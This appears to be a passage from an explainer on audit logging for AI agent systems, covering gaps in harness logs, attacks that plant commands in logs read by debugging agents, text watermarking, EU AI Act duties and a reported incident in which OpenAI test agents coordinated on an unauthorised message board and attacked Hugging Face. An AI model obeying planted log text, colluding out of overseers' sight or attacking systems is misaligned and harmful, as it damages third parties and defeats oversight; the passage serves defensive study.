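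Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent's harness accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind left tool calls out of the logs in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

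These tests used coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that the agent's software can't reach or bypass the outside record. Recording only the exchanges with the model also wouldn't be enough. When Dai and colleagues made a harness give the same false test result to the model and the log, that result also appeared in the outside record of exchanges between the harness and the model. The separate record of processes showed that the result was false in all 11 runs that had a failed test to falsify.

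For the Norden system, the mail server can keep the independent record. If the agents' log ends at E6 and verifies, it could come from a run with one e-mail or from a run in which the software sent the second e-mail without recording it. The entries and hashes would be the same in both cases, so checking only the agents' log cannot establish that the copies stayed inside the firm. For the same reason, checking E7 alone cannot distinguish the two Norden runs.

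Zhao proves a general version of this result and points out that one reliably recorded violation is enough to disprove the claim that agents sent only approved e-mails. Confirming the claim requires evidence that no e-mail is missing from the log, such as records from a mail server that every message must pass through.

### Logs as a route for attackers

A more complete log also contains more of the attacker's text, which can mislead a model that analyses the log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) notes that ordinary security logs have this problem by design, because they record whatever an attacker sends.

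*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and could issue commands. The test used 32 attack texts, with five attempts each, and the test software intercepted every command before it ran. The table shows how often some of the models issued the planted command exactly as written.

| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to investigate and report |
|---|---|---|
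| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so some of its failures reflect a general tendency to act on commands in logs. Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted text in 80% of trials but issued a dangerous command in 15.6%. Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 attack texts in logs and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same texts outside logs.

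*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on three models that analyse security logs. The attacks, whose aims included hiding activity and creating false alarms, succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. Attacks split across several log entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks reduced attack success by 90.4%, but 8.4% of the vulnerability remained.

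Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, demonstrated a similar one called Ghostjacking on agents that read logs and alerts from commercial services. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet reports that one version worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, even though a firewall had blocked the requests that carried the attack text. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

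A model that analyses the Norden log should therefore have no tools for sending e-mail or changing systems. Text planted in the log then couldn't trigger another harmful action, though it could still distort the model's conclusions. Ordinary code should check addresses, sources and parent events where it can, using fields that the surrounding software writes and that a document's text can't change.

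### When only the text survives

If the log is gone, an investigator may still have the system's final answer. Nian and colleagues' method marks each agent's word choices with a secret key. In tests on systems of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that compared the text with samples of each agent's writing got 73% to 77% right, and two language models each got less than 33% right.

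The team also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and tried to find the agent behind each failure. Without the marks, the three standard methods identified the right agent in at most 4.2% of cases. With the marks, accuracy was between 21.5% and 24.5%, still below the 33% to 54% the same methods achieved on complete marked logs. Accuracy in finding the exact step remained below 15%.

The method needs enough text to detect a statistical pattern, and extensive rewriting weakens that pattern. Nian and colleagues did not study attackers who forge or remove the marks. The method might help the Norden firm if an agent's long report had been pasted into another document. The archive address alone would be too short, and the invoice copies contain no text written by the agents.

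### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine its records. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

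The records showed the investigators in detail how the agents coordinated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the investigators identified the agent that set up the main board and found that more than 50 others had joined within hours. They also identified a coordinator that issued about 10% of all assignments when it was active.

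To trace the effects of those assignments, the investigators examined the runs of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. If the sample was random, the 95% interval for the share of all such agents that received this work is about 17% to 48%. These figures measure how widely the assignments spread, not whether they changed what the agents did.

These agents were not supposed to communicate, so a log of only approved delegations would have contained none of the assignments. Investigators could trace the assignments because the board's messages and the records of each agent's runs had survived. An audit trail must therefore cover every channel that agents can write to, including shared files and software services.

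The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside researchers' investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although the wider incident lasted two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth. The researchers therefore had less evidence for judging how the behaviour had developed and whether the earlier records supported OpenAI's account.

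Because there was so much text, the investigators used AI models to help analyse the records. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and he called the AI analysis "very credulous". The agents had written that reasoning in the course of their work, so misleading text doesn't have to come from an outside attacker.

Logs alone may not explain why a model behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that investigators establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the behaviour came from training. To answer the last question, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and examine their training data. An operator should therefore preserve the model version and safeguard settings along with the log,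 or these tests may become impossible.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name, while deployers use it in their work.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
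| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. |
| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. |

Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the 2026 amendment, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I.

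Annex III lists recruitment, so a system that scores CVs, as in David C's example, would normally count as high-risk. Invoice handling is not on the list, so the Norden firm would probably have no logging duty under these articles.

Even a high-risk system could comply without keeping all the evidence discussed here. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't specify individual fields. Zhao notes that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Six months of logs may also be too little to trace poisoned memory. If an agent saves the false account number in January and another agent uses it in September, the January log could already have been deleted.

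### Privacy and storage against evidence

Full tool results show an investigator the exact text an agent read, so they may include bank details, private messages and personal data. Keeping a second record from another source adds another place where this information could leak. Zhao suggests limiting the second record to the fields needed to check a particular claim, and restricting access and retention. For the two Norden e-mails, the mail server could keep the time, the sending account, the recipient and a hash of each attachment, but not the attachments.

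*aiAuthZ* lets an operator honor requests to erase personal data without breaking the log's hash chain. Deleting an entry would break the chain, so *aiAuthZ* chains hashes of the content instead of the content itself. The operator can then erase the encrypted text and record the erasure as a new entry. The log still shows that a decision took place and what its outcome was.

After such an erasure, an investigator could no longer search the result at E3 for the archive address or replay the run from the log. But if the document collection still held D7, the investigator could hash it and check it against the hash in the log. A plain hash may not protect short items, because anyone with a list of likely e-mail addresses could hash each one and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing and deleting that value along with the text.

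Storage costs depend heavily on how the operator saves a model's context. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls and its context grows by 1,000 tokens before each one. Saving the whole context every time takes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens.

Saving each new part of the model's input once takes 20,000 tokens, and a list of hashes for each call shows which parts the model received and in what order. Dai and colleagues needed an outside record about 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. The version they stored was 2.78 times as large, because two of the harnesses rewrote their complete log at every step and the team kept every copy.

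The firm can keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. Agent identities, parent events, recipients, approvals and hashes take little space, so the firm could keep them for years, subject to data protection law. It could encrypt the full text, restrict access to it and delete it sooner unless someone has opened an investigation. If an investigator learned of the Norden attack a year later, after the full text had been deleted, they could still find E7, its recipient and the order behind it, but it would be much harder to prove that the address came from D7 without the text from E3 and E4.
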